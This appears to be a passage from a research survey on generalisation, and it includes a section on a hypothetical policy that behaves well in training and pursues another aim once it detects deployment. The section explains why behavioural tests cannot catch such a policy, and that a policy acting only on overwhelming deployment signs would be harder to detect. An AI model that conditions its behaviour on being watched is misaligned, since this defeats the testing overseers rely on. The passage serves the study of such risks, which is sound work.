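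A calculation shows one way this could happen. Let the output be b + w · s, where s is a cue that equals 1 in training and 0 in use. Suppose b = 0 and w = 1 at first, so the output is 1 in training and 0 in use. Now suppose training also penalises large weights through b² + w². Every pair with b + w = 1 fits the training data, and among these pairs the penalty is smallest at b = w = 0.5. Moving to that pair changes the output in use from 0 to 0.5, while the output in training stays at 1.

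Variety in the training data can prevent this. When the tags varied between English, French and German, the model continued to follow a Spanish tag. The outcome also depended on small details. Training only on Spanish tags didn't stop the model from following an English one. Training it to mention plants made it mention plants when asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants didn't make it mention elephants when asked for cats. These results don't support any general rule about which of two compatible behaviours persists.

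### A sign that training is over

The most important boundary may be the one between training and deployment. Let c be 0 for every input during training and 1 for every input after release. Suppose one policy behaves well for both values of c, while another behaves well when c = 0 but pursues some other aim when c = 1. Developers can't tell the two apart with any number of tests run at c = 0. The corner pixel example has the same problem, with the pixel's colour in the role of c.

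The second policy uses c, which changes completely after release, so the transfer theorem of Aaronson and colleagues gives no guarantee for it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that standard testing can't assure safety, because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways.

The argument assumes that the inputs contain a reliable sign of deployment and that the model can detect it. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use, though not necessarily without error. Suppose the second policy mistakes one test in a hundred for real use and misbehaves in a tenth of those cases. It then fails one test in a thousand, so about 3,000 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A policy that misbehaves only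 when the signs of deployment are overwhelming would be much harder to catch.

It also assumes that c never varies in training. If 1% of training inputs carried the same signs as real use, and were otherwise typical of it, the weight ratio would be 0.01 instead of zero. Aaronson and colleagues' bound would then give a guarantee again, but it would require roughly 100 times as many examples. Such inputs could come from records of real conversations. Invented emergencies are a worse source because their strangeness may mark them as tests. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that constant features of the training data, such as a fixed opening instruction, can also lead a model to learn a behaviour only for inputs that contain them.

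Collecting data from real use may not be enough if the sign keeps changing. Barzdukas and colleagues built another mixture whose policies depended on a year given in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but didn't change its performance on 2027 tasks. If a developer retrained such a model every year, it would still do poorly on each new year's tasks until the next retraining.

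The argument also depends on nothing else favouring the first policy. A learner that prefers sparse functions would choose the first policy if both used the same features apart from c. But good behaviour may take more features to describe than "do whatever earns the reward". In the formula for tied policies, the one with more initial weight wins, so what the model learned before reinforcement learning could determine which policy results. The argument shows only that good behaviour in training isn't evidence against the second policy, and doesn't give a probability that training produces it.

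Finally, the argument applies only to behavioral tests. Someone who could determine whether the model's answers depend on c could tell the two policies apart before deployment. Probes might help, but a probe fitted during training would have to keep working across the same boundary.

### Looking things up instead of extrapolating

Wang and colleagues draw a different lesson from these difficulties. They argue that unfamiliar inputs are a structurally distinct problem for large pretrained models, and that adjusting the model can't fully solve it. Their central idea is a *parameter coverage ceiling*. For a set Θ of parameter settings that developers could practically reach, the inputs within reach are

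{x : some setting in Θ has an expected loss of at most ε on x}

They claim that some inputs, such as questions about yesterday's news and exact arithmetic with many digits, stay out of reach for any practical Θ. They define an *agentic* system as one that diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between several responses, can use resources outside the model, and checks the result. Such a system could search for the news or call a calculator, and so reach inputs that the model alone can't.

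Wang and colleagues concede that their proof of this extension is true by construction, since adding a useful resource can only enlarge the set. They sketch an argument for the claim that a ceiling exists. They also acknowledge the objections that larger models may close some of the gaps, that "agentic" may be a new name for retrieval and tool use, and that their definition may exclude many systems already in use.

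The comparison is also uneven because, for yesterday's news, the methods that adjust the model receive only unlabelled inputs, while the agent receives a corpus that someone updates every day. Fine-tuning on the same corpus could supply many of the same facts, though more slowly and at greater cost. Arithmetic is a better example, because a calculator performs a computation that a network may not do reliably however much data it has.

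External resources also don't remove the boundary. After a search, the model's input is the question plus the pages it found, and the learned function still has to give a good answer to that longer input. The system must also recognise when it needs to search. Wang and colleagues say it can do this without the training data, using only signs that it is handling an input badly. But they also stress that language models often fail silently, with fluent and confident wrong answers, and such signs are hardest to find in those cases.
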